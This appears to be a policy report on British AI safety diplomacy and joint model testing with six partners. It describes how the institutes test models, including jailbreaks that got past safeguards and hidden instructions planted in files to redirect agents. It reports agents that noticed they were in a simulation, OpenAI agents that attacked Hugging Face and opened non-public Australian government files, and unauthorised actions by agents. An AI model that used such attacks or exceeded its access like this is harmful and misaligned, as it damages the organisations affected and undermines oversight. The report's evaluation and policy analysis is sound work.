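Although Trump rejected international control of AI, American and Chinese officials were discussing a communication channel for AI concerns that same week, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. A year earlier, Trump had told the assembly that he wanted to use AI to verify a ban on biological weapons, though he offered few details, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He seems comfortable with direct talks between governments and with international projects that use AI as a tool, but he objects to an institution that could tell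 American developers what to do. British cooperation with CAISI avoids that objection because it would give neither institute power over the other country's companies.

### Why Britain stays close

Burnham responded to Trump's speech by telling the UN that Britain could be an "honest broker" on AI, citing its close ties with the United States, its improving relationship with the EU, and its decent relations with China and India, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. He plans to pursue common standards through the G20. Britain would be of little use as a broker if Washington ignored it, so the plan requires good relations with Trump, who opposes its likely result.

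Access to models is a more practical reason to cooperate. British officials have told AI companies that they expect "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, but UK AISI cannot force a company to provide it. In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the report in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If CAISI had tested the same model and the two institutes had a working relationship, British researchers could ask their American colleagues what they had found, as far as the company's contract allowed.

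The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, calls UK AISI the anchor of British leadership in international discussions of AI, and suggests that specialised British companies could give the country bargaining power with both the United States and China. This is plausible as long as the institute can test the newest models, but a few more refusals like the one reported in September would weaken the argument considerably.

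Some critics think Britain concedes too much for the relationship. Kirkwood questions what Britain gains from the Technology Prosperity Deal and whether ministers will give up digital regulation to keep it. The risk to AI safety is indirect, because the tax and the online safety rules do not govern how developers test frontier models. But a government that has just made concessions on one set of technology rules to avoid tariffs would find it harder to introduce another, and a British law requiring access to frontier models would mainly affect American companies.

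British ministers have also sought partners besides the United States. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, promised to work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She said many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI after it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

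### What lasted

Neither government appears to have announced the end of the 2024 memorandum, and neither has published an account of how it is working. The best evidence that the institutes are still in contact is Burnham's statement to the UN that UK AISI works hand in glove with the United States and the leading developers. He had an obvious interest in saying this, since he was asking other countries to accept British leadership, but it would have been a needless risk if the Americans in the room knew it was false. Some contact therefore very probably continues, but its extent is unknown, as is whether the suspension delayed any staff exchanges or research.

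The evidence on security ties is firmer. The UK and the US began a new defence partnership in September 2026, nine months after one of them suspended the technology deal. Neither government had been in office when Donelan and Raimondo signed their memorandum. *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, also describes deep cooperation on security, technology and finance despite public disagreements.

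The agreements' non-binding form probably helped cooperation continue. Nobody had to renegotiate a treaty when the American institute dropped "safety" from its name, and researchers could keep comparing test methods during their ministers' dispute over beef. The non-binding form also let the United States stop the larger deal with a social media post.

British and American leaders no longer speak about AI safety in the same terms. In 2024 a minister from each country signed a joint document on the subject. On 22 September 2026 Burnham told the UN General Assembly that the world must heed the warnings about AI, hours after Trump had ridiculed them from the same stage. Trump also announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the two governments may have to negotiate which term to use in the title of their next joint text.

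## What joint testing has produced

According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), evaluations are useful in agreements between governments because they give decision-makers a shared language on AI safety. The public record of joint tests is mainly two British-American tests of unreleased models in late 2024 and three exercises by a larger network of institutes, the last in July 2025.

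### The steps of a joint test

The institutes need access to a model before they can test it. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone can download and run such an "open-weight" model. Many of the most capable models are closed, so testers have to use them through the company's systems, and before release they need the company's agreement to do so.

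The institutes then choose a subject to test, such as fraud. They also have to pick the prompts (the questions or instructions they will give the model), translate them if necessary, and define what counts as a bad answer. One institute can then run the tests for everybody, or several can run the same tests separately and see whether their results match.

A test can produce thousands of answers, so institutes often use a second AI model, known as a judge model, to grade them. People then grade the answers too, and the institutes compare the two sets of grades.

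Finally, the institutes decide what to publish. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) names the two models in the network's second exercise but reports the results under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) doesn't name the models in the third exercise. Both reports are mainly about test methods. Anonymity probably made it easier for so many governments to agree on a text, but it also means that a hospital choosing between those models could not use the results.

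### Two unreleased models in 2024

The British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The institutes published the results in November and December 2024, each time after the model had gone on sale. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, as well as safeguards in Claude's case.

The institutes found that both models performed roughly as well as the best comparable models of the time, with some exceptions. For example, o1 solved several cryptography problems that the others had not. The testers also got past most of the Claude safeguards they tried, as researchers had already done with other companies' models. Both models are long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

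In joint testing, each institute ran its own tests and the two then compared findings. This involves less collaboration than a shared laboratory, but two teams with different methods are less likely to miss the same problem.

The two institutes do not appear to have published another report of this kind in 2025 or 2026. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how both institutes had helped them find weaknesses in their safeguards, but these were the companies' own accounts.

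### The institutes' network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, whose members first met in San Francisco that November. The ten members are the UK, the six partners covered in this report (Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan and the US), Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. When the network dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025, UK AISI became its coordinator.

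Members can choose which exercises to join. The United States co-led the first but did not take part in the third, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). The study found no published exercise after July 2025.

| Exercise | Models | Material | Institutes that ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Included Swahili and Yoruba | US, UK and Singapore |
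| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Ten languages, five kinds of harm | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each |
| Agents: leaks and fraud, July 2025 | One closed and one open-weight model, unnamed | Nine languages, 156 tasks in each | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | Two open models, unnamed | 119 hacking puzzles | UK, EU and Australia |

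The pilot's report names only the three institutes that led it, so little is known about who did what. Anyone could download Llama, so the pilot probably fulfilled the British and American promise to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The tests of Claude and o1 did not, since neither was public at the time. The February 2025 exercise also had a separate part on cybersecurity.

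### Do safeguards work in other languages?

Developers do much of their safety work in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Korean. Nine of the network's members tested this under Singapore's leadership. They took English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, added jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions), and produced over 6,000 new translations.

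On average, human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, usually by no more than 10 to 15 percentage points. They also did worse in Japanese and Mandarin, so the problem was not limited to languages with little training data. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. In the Japanese institute's own runs, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

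English did not always score highest. On privacy, it was about 8 points below the top-scoring language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

In a common failure, the model warned the user that a request was illegal and then helped anyway. The judge model often accepted such answers because of the warning. It disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese.

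Vij and colleagues acknowledge the exercise's weaknesses. They used a single run for most languages, and few people checked the grades. The models also often replied in the wrong language. One of them answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, so its Cantonese score is partly based on English answers. The figures are not reliable enough to rank the languages by safety, but the general finding that English results do not carry over to other languages is believable because it appeared in both models.

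### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents. An agent can do damage by acting as well as by giving bad advice, so the institutes supplied simulated tools, such as one for searching GitHub, and recorded every step. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was vague or risky in a less obvious way. In one of these, the user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

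The closed model passed 46% of the fraud and leak tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The open-weight model averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. These rates are far below those in the language exercise, but Seah and colleagues caution that the two exercises used different models and subjects.

Another reason not to read a 23% pass rate as 77% dangerous behaviour is that an agent could fail some harmless tasks because it didn't manage to use its tools. In English, such breakdowns occurred in about 30% of harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore measures competence as well as safety. A more capable agent might pass more harmless tasks and also do more harm when it obeyed a criminal request. The institutes concluded that separate rates for each type of task are more useful than one overall figure.

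The testers also found practical problems that chat tests do not have. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could stop working. Some agents noticed they were in a simulation, including one that created a fake identity as instructed while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly. An agent that knows it is being tested may behave differently in real use, so unrealistic tools can make the results misleading.

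Drawing on lessons from the previous exercise, the institutes used two judge models instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts off the main sheet that human graders used. The judges still often disagreed with people, one on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, depending on the language. They were usually too lenient, and they were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

#### The British-led cyber tests

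UK AISI led the cybersecurity part and ran the tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The agents had to find hidden pieces of text in deliberately vulnerable systems, a standard training exercise for security experts. The institutes used two public sets of puzzles and changed settings one at a time to see which affected the score.

Most of the variables tested had little effect. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing individual tools made a significant difference. The choice of puzzle set mattered most, since one set was much harder than the other for both models.

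The most useful results concern how many tokens and attempts a test needs. Tokens are short pieces of text, and testers limit how many an agent can use on each attempt. Doubling one model's limit of 2.5 million tokens hardly improved its score, even though it had reached that limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles. For both models, additional tokens brought little benefit even before 1 million, and running more than five attempts per puzzle did little to reduce the uncertainty in the results.

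The institutes had allowed ten attempts per puzzle, each of up to 2.5 million tokens, for a maximum of 25 million. Five attempts of 1 million tokens would cut that maximum by four fifths, which would help an institute with a small computing budget. Newer models may make better use of long attempts, so testers would have to recheck the limit for each generation.

The United States did not take part, but the institutes used a version of the harder puzzle set that CAISI, the American centre, had published online. Governments can therefore still cooperate through published test software when one of them does not participate.

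### How the same test produces different scores

Suppose two institutes receive the same 400 answers to Japanese prompts. One has a judge model grade them and the other uses people. The Japanese institute compared exactly these two methods in the language exercise, with the following results for one of the models:

| | Judge model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers | 41 | 81 |
| Acceptable answers | 359 | 319 |
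| Share acceptable | 89.8% | 79.8% |

If both governments required a score of at least 85%, the model would pass in one country and fail in the other with the same answers. The judge rejected 41 of the 81 answers that people rejected and accepted the other 40. It rejected no answers here that people accepted. An institute could trust such a judge's rejections but would still need people to check the answers it accepts.

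The real gap may be even larger. The human graders in that exercise could see the judge's verdicts, which might have influenced them.

Translating the prompts can also change the score. In one English prompt, the user asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds innocent. If the model refused in English and helped in Malay, its Malay safeguards would look weaker even though the request was different.

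Even an accurately translated test may not work in every country, because laws differ. A prompt meant to test respect for copyright asked for the full text of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but Canadian graders pointed out that the poem was out of copyright in Canada, so the request was legal there. An institute in a country where the copyright still applied could grade the same answer the opposite way.

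Test settings also affect the results. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. In the cyber tests, high temperatures lowered one model's score but hardly affected the other's, probably because two further settings already limited the second model's choices. Two institutes using temperatures of 0.7 and 1.15 could therefore disagree about the first model and agree about the second.

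Institutes also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. If an agent solves a puzzle in three attempts out of ten, its average score is 30%, but it gets full marks if one success is enough. Mixed results like this were common, occurring on 39 of the 79 puzzles in the easier set for one model and on 45 for the other. The average is better for judging reliability, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so danger is better judged by whether the agent ever succeeds.

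Two institutes that want comparable scores need to share their translations, grading rules and settings along with the prompts. This tedious work is probably the network's main achievement so far.

### Who does the work

An institute can take part in a joint exercise without being able to run such a test itself. Adan and colleagues reviewed every member's role and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia ran tests in both later exercises. There is no documented case of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the joint exercises.

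Canada's role in the testing is relevant to Britain because the two countries plan to explore coordinated evaluations. Canadian staff translated prompts, graded answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, which required skills that few other members had. They may have preferred this role, and the documents do not show whether they could have run the models. But if Britain wants a partner that can check its results independently, it would help if Canada ran part of the next test on its own computers.

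Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring rules. Kiswahili was one of the languages in which the judge models were least reliable. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the tools, though they do not claim that this division of work caused the unreliability.

The UK has done much of the best-known testing alone. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and has published findings on Anthropic's Mythos 5, including unauthorised actions by agents. The network's exercises have produced shared methods and translated test sets, but no published warning about an unreleased frontier model. Among the published joint work, only the British-American tests of 2024 examined models before release.

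### The model that UK AISI did not get

Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The company launched the model on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites the *Financial Times* report that similar American organisations had received it.

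In June the US government had already temporarily barred foreigners from using two earlier Anthropic models after learning of a way around their safeguards. The European Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the *Financial Times* article, quotes a British government source who feared that UK AISI might lose access to the most advanced models in general. Anthropic had presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, two of the areas where governments most want early warning.

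Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper, but had said the week before that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. It said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic gave no reason for the restriction in that statement, and Bloomberg reported that it had not given the institute one either, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

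The reason was probably a request from Washington. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint, a senior American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems first and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. This policy is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had already finished their review. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, says that Anthropic refused for the second time in a month, but the other reports name only Mythos 5.1.

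The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested Astra only the week before. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added that the institute could still test a range of models that represented the industry's main advances. This is a reasonable defence of its work as a whole, but testing Astra cannot reveal a fault that only Mythos 5.1 has. In its report for The Business Times, Reuters noted a wider concern that the voluntary cooperation Britain relies on might be too weak for the growing threats from AI.

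On 12 October Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and was working with the US government and major developers to assess them, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. Bloomberg described this as a reversal of the American policy and a success for Burnham. Narayan did not list all the models, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. When reporters asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

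His caution is justified, because Britain appeared to lose and regain some of its access within six weeks, with no published change to its law or agreements. The United States understandably wants to fix its own systems before others learn how a new model could attack them. Britain could accept that but ask that UK AISI receive each model a set number of days after the American review begins, and before release. The two institutes could also review a model together, as they did in 2024.

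## Small groups of ministers

Britain and its six partners would need 21 agreements to link every pair, but a group can make the same promise in one text. A group can also agree on one way to test models, which would avoid conflicting scores like those in the institutes' joint exercises.

Agreement in a small group takes time because every member has to accept the wording, and the least willing member often limits how much the others can promise. Ministers are also likely to speak less openly in a group. A British minister might tell one trusted counterpart that a company has refused to hand over a model, but would hesitate to say so in front of the company's home government.

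These drawbacks depend partly on how the group chooses its members. The G7 has fixed members, who have to work together even when they disagree. Five Eyes also has fixed members, but they already trust each other with intelligence. A minister who invites colleagues for a single purpose can leave out anyone likely to object. The table shows which groups each of the seven parties belongs to.

| Party | G7 | Five Eyes | Canada's meeting of 18 September 2026 |
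|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Likely, unconfirmed |
| Australia | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Host |
| France | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Japan | Yes | No | Unknown |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Unknown, perhaps absent |
| European Union | Takes part alongside the seven countries | No | Unknown |

### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when it held the G7's rotating presidency. The process's main product for companies is a voluntary code of conduct, with no penalty for ignoring it. Under the code, developers of advanced AI should identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life.

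Since February 2025, developers have been able to report publicly on how they follow the code by answering a common set of questions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes their answers. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round in April 2025 and 31 in the revised version of October 2026, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Seven were Japanese each time. A supporters' group, which any government can join, had grown to 69 countries and the EU by August 2026.

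This is the closest thing the G7 has to a single standard, and two governments alone could not easily have persuaded 31 organisations to answer the same questions. However, the developers describe their own conduct, so a reader can compare what two companies say they do about biological risks, for example, but cannot tell whether they do it.

### From Montreal to Paris

AI safety was a minor subject when G7 ministers met in Montreal on 8 and 9 December 2025. The AI section of their *G7 2025 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration*, titled "Artificial Intelligence for Growth", is mostly about helping small firms adopt the technology. On safety, the ministers recognised a need for more trust in AI, encouraged deeper cooperation and supported the Hiroshima reports. They also asked the OECD to consider guidance to help people understand the reports, which suggests that the first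 ones were hard to use. They did not mention the institutes' network. Canada signed separate bilateral agreements around the same meeting.

National leaders had already chosen this direction at their summit in Kananaskis, Canada, that June. The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, counted 47 commitments in the leaders' statement on AI and found that only eight recognised any risks.

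The ministers went further in Paris on 29 May 2026, when they made secure AI their first priority in the *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026). They warned that models could have design flaws or weaknesses that attackers exploit, and that criminals or hostile states could use models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The UK government's summary page, *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), lists this subject as "AI safety", but the declaration itself uses "safety" only in connection with children and other internet users.

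The ministers set one new task on AI risk, which was for France to start discussions with members of the institutes' network, the OECD and others on making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. These frameworks are procedures for deciding how dangerous a model is. Making them comparable is a more modest aim than agreeing on a single framework, but it could still be useful, because a government needs to know whether one developer's "high" risk rating means the same as another's numbered level.

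The UK government's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online* led with another result, a set of shared principles on matters such as age checks and AI chatbots. These principles may protect children from harmful conversations, but they would not stop a model from helping someone attack a power station.

### The October statement

G7 ministers discussed frontier AI again at an online meeting on 20 October 2026. All seven countries, the EU and the OECD took part. The AI session was smaller than the one on protecting young people, to which France also invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea.

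The list of dangers had grown since May, and according to 春夏冬 the chair's statement includes unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control over a model. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face between the two meetings, which probably made this risk harder to leave out. The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release, and saw a need for a coordinated approach to sharing information on risks and incidents. Jiji Press reports that they also agreed to consider common methods of risk assessment. This goes beyond the comparisons they had planned in Paris, but it does not commit them to adopting common methods.

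In Paris the ministers issued a declaration in their own name, but in October France published a statement as chair, which usually gives other members more room to disagree with individual sentences. One sentence in the statement attributes the view that the opportunities and risks are global to the French presidency alone. The United States may have objected to it, given Trump's speech at the UN four weeks earlier, but nobody has explained the wording. American participation in a meeting about loss of control is still useful, because the G7 is one of the few places where British ministers can raise the subject with Washington and several other allies at once.

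The most interesting proposal in the statement concerns the G7's own organisation. Four groups of officials already handle parts of the problem:

- a digital and technology group;
- a group of national cybersecurity agencies;
- a group of cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors;
- a cyber group under the foreign ministers.

If an AI agent attacked banks in several countries, all four could have a role and none would clearly be in charge. The ministers therefore discussed a high-level group to coordinate the work, including during a fast-moving crisis. 春夏冬 stresses that this is only one option and that the G7 has not decided to create the group. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so the group will probably not be created unless the US government wants it.

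### Five Eyes and cyber risk

The Cabinet Office says the Five Eyes countries jointly called on organisations in June 2026 to act on the rapidly evolving cyber risk from AI. It attributes the call to the "cyber security partnership", so national cyber agencies probably issued it. If so, the call was not ministerial dialogue in the sense used here, although ministers cited it four months later when Britain and Canada renewed their partnership.

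Five Eyes is well suited to dealing with hacking because its members can compare secret evidence about attackers and publish only the advice. A bank has to take some of that advice on trust, but it can repair its software without knowing which intelligence source detected the attack. The group is less suited to agreeing how to test models, because France, Japan and the EU are not members and the EU enforces the most extensive law on the subject.

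A case from the same month shows how much membership can matter. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government website with Medicare statistics and opened non-public files. OpenAI notified Australia only on 10 September, by emailing a department's generic address, according to Global News' *G7, G20 working on ‘pragmatic’ approach to AI regulation, minister says*. On 25 September, two days after the Australian prime minister disclosed the breach, Solomon said that countries needed something like a "red phone", the Cold War crisis link between Washington and Moscow.

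Australia would have been part of a Five Eyes hotline but not a G7 one. But no hotline between governments could have helped until at least one of them knew about the breach. For an incident like this, a reporting deadline for companies would probably be more useful than another hotline.

### Who came on 18 September?

Neither Canada nor Britain appears to have published a statement from Solomon's meeting on 18 September 2026 or a list of the ministers who joined it. The Canadian Press called them "G20 ministers", which doesn't rule out any of the seven parties, since all belong to the G20. The Cabinet Office called them "like-minded ministers", which is even vaguer.

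The US Department of Commerce and the White House science office had hosted the G20's own technology ministerial, a separate two-day event in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about two weeks earlier, according to *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026). The ministers there adopted a consensus statement on AI and several other subjects. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Solomon says Canada will stick with its own AI rules* that American officials and AI executives at the event urged other countries to keep new regulation to a minimum. Solomon answered that Canada would protect its people "on our own terms".

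He most likely invited a selection of ministers from G20 countries, which would make both descriptions true. Only Canada's attendance is certain. Britain probably took part, because the Cabinet Office later cited the meeting as part of a series of actions by both countries. The European Commission plausibly attended too. Two days before the meeting, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to work with "like-minded partners like Canada, the United Kingdom and others" on testing and early warning, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). There is no good evidence either way for Australia, France or Japan.

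The United States is the least certain to have attended. Its government had just argued against new rules, and ministers who wanted them could speak more freely in its absence. The missing attendance list matters because it would show whether the meeting was a chance to persuade the government with the most influence over developers or a chance for the others to plan what to do without it.

No action agreed at the meeting has been made public. Solomon spoke to his G7 counterparts on 22 September about a new safety body, and said the next day that Canada was working "alongside our partners" on regulation. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to its domestic legislation and its funding for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to Karadeglija. The G7's October meeting covered similar topics, but it followed up the Paris meeting and the leaders' summit,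 so it might have taken place anyway.

### Carney's technology stability board

The new body that Solomon discussed was Prime Minister Mark Carney's idea. Carney is a former governor of both the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England, and sees AI partly as a financial regulator would. In June 2026, after American restrictions had forced Anthropic to shut down two models, he compared reliance on a few powerful models with the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The comparison works well for dependence, because if thousands of firms use the same model, its sudden loss affects all of them at once.

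Three days later, G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives at their summit in Évian, France. OpenAI's Chris Lehane later told reporters that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed an international forum to set standards for advanced models, and that Carney had likened it to the Financial Stability Board (FSB). *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026) adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly wanted the United States to lead, and that Carney reportedly accepted that it could. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that the executives also wanted to exclude China.

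In mid-September Carney publicly called for a "technology stability board" along the lines of the Financial Stability Board. Solomon was then more specific, saying the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity.

#### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about two dozen countries, including the United States and China, and coordinates their work with that of international standard-setting bodies. Its charter creates no legal obligations, and the board cannot fine a bank or overrule a government.

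The board's influence comes from its members' powers at home. In 2015, for example, it agreed on how much capital and debt the world's largest banks should have to absorb losses, so that investors rather than taxpayers would pay if one failed. National regulators then wrote the standard into their rules and enforced it. The board publishes reports on which members have kept their promises, and members review each other's systems. A country that falls behind risks embarrassment and awkward questions from investors.

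The FSB also warns governments about new dangers, now including AI. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in August 2026 that many countries had no procedures for managing the release of advanced models, according to Dayanc's *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks* (2026). LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* reports that he asked for more testing before and after release and better reporting of incidents in a speech in Zurich in November. But the FSB is concerned with finance, so a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is outside its normal work unless the consequences affect financial markets.

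#### What would carry over to AI

Mutual review would transfer best to AI safety. Canadian and Japanese experts could examine how UK AISI tests models and publish their criticisms without any government giving up authority. The FSB's yearly list of banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system also has an obvious equivalent in a much shorter list of the developers whose models deserve the closest attention.

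Enforcement would be much harder to copy. Bank supervisors can inspect a bank and restrict its business, while most of the AI institutes, including UK AISI, have no comparable powers. Without stronger national laws, members of the new board could agree on an excellent standard but have no way to make a company follow it.

Measurement is another weakness. Bank regulators argue about how to count capital, but they have had decades to develop common accounting rules, and AI testers still have no equivalent. A foreign bank also normally needs permission to take deposits in Britain, while people there can download an open-weight model.

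Solomon's board would also differ from the FSB by evaluating models itself, whereas the FSB leaves the inspection of individual banks to national supervisors. The board would need skilled staff, computers and access to trade secrets, and developers might have to wait for its verdict before releasing a model. A cheaper design would let the national institutes run the tests and have the board compare the results. The work would still be uneven, because the institutes' budgets differ. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the American centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's.

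#### Objections and present status

Carney's critics do not all want the same thing. According to CityNews, the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, suspects that American companies are calling for a slowdown to keep their lead. His suspicion is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the standards, but it doesn't count against tests that apply equally to all of them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) makes a related case for including governments and civil society in the process and making the results enforceable, which would require legal powers that the FSB lacks.

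American participation is the larger problem. In June Carney could imagine the United States leading the new body, but Trump's UN speech in September made that unlikely. Some advocates would start without the United States. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) reports that one speaker at an event claimed many people at the big American developers wanted "middle powers" to act. This is weak evidence, because the speaker was anonymous and the sample is unknown. A board without the United States could still compare test methods and share warnings, but it would depend on the American developers' goodwill for access to most frontier models.

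Nobody had launched or formally announced Carney's board by 22 September. The high-level group that the G7 considered in October would be a much smaller step, because it would coordinate officials rather than test models. No government appears to have set a date, budget or membership for the board by early December. By then, Burnham was promoting a separate agreement through the G20 whose aims included independent checks on developers, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

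## How the talks relate to AI summits, the UN and the G20

Large international gatherings can affect Britain's talks with its six partners in four ways. Britain and a partner may carry out a commitment made at a summit, or prepare a text that a summit later adopts. Their ministers may hold their talks at a summit. If a summit text fails, the two sides may continue working together without it.

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. The table shows which of the seven parties (Britain and its six partners) endorsed each summit's main text.

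| Summit | Main result on safety | Endorsed by | Related British agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI; support for an international scientific report | All seven | US memorandum, April 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Declaration on safe AI; plan for a network of institutes | All seven | Canadian partnership, announced the day before |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, with little on frontier risks | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, EU | None found |
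| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration with voluntary measures on secure and trustworthy AI | All seven | None found |

### Bletchley and the promises that followed

The British institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute at Bletchley that November. International work was part of its purpose from the start. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers said its evidence on risks would lay the foundations for "technically grounded international governance".

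At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU declared that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They did not call for bilateral agreements. The UK-US memorandum, which fulfilled a promise Gina Raimondo made at Bletchley, is still the clearest case of two governments carrying out a summit commitment.

Governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on what frontier AI can do and how it might cause harm. Britain commissioned the report and its institute hosted the secretariat, as DSIT explained in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, and the full report came out shortly before the Paris summit. Britain had the staff and money to do most of the organising, so this promise did not need a bilateral agreement.

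### Did bilateral talks prepare the Seoul text?

In Seoul, the leaders backed a network of AI safety institutes. Britain had by then announced partnerships with France, the United States and Canada, and had promised in its memorandum with the United States to seek similar arrangements elsewhere. These talks may have prepared the way for the leaders' text.

The dates only partly support this. Britain and Canada published their statement on 20 May 2024, the day before the leaders met. Diplomats have usually finished a summit text by then, so the statement's passage on a network probably reflected the Seoul draft rather than shaping it. The American memorandum is more likely to have shaped the text because it came seven weeks earlier. It gave other governments an existing partnership between two institutes to join, but no published drafting history shows how much this mattered.

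On the second day in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, including all seven parties, planned to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. They hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. Pairs of institutes could have done much of this work, since a threshold is useless without a test for whether a model has crossed it. But Britain did not take on the task in any of the texts it has published with its six partners, and the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

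### Summits as a place to meet

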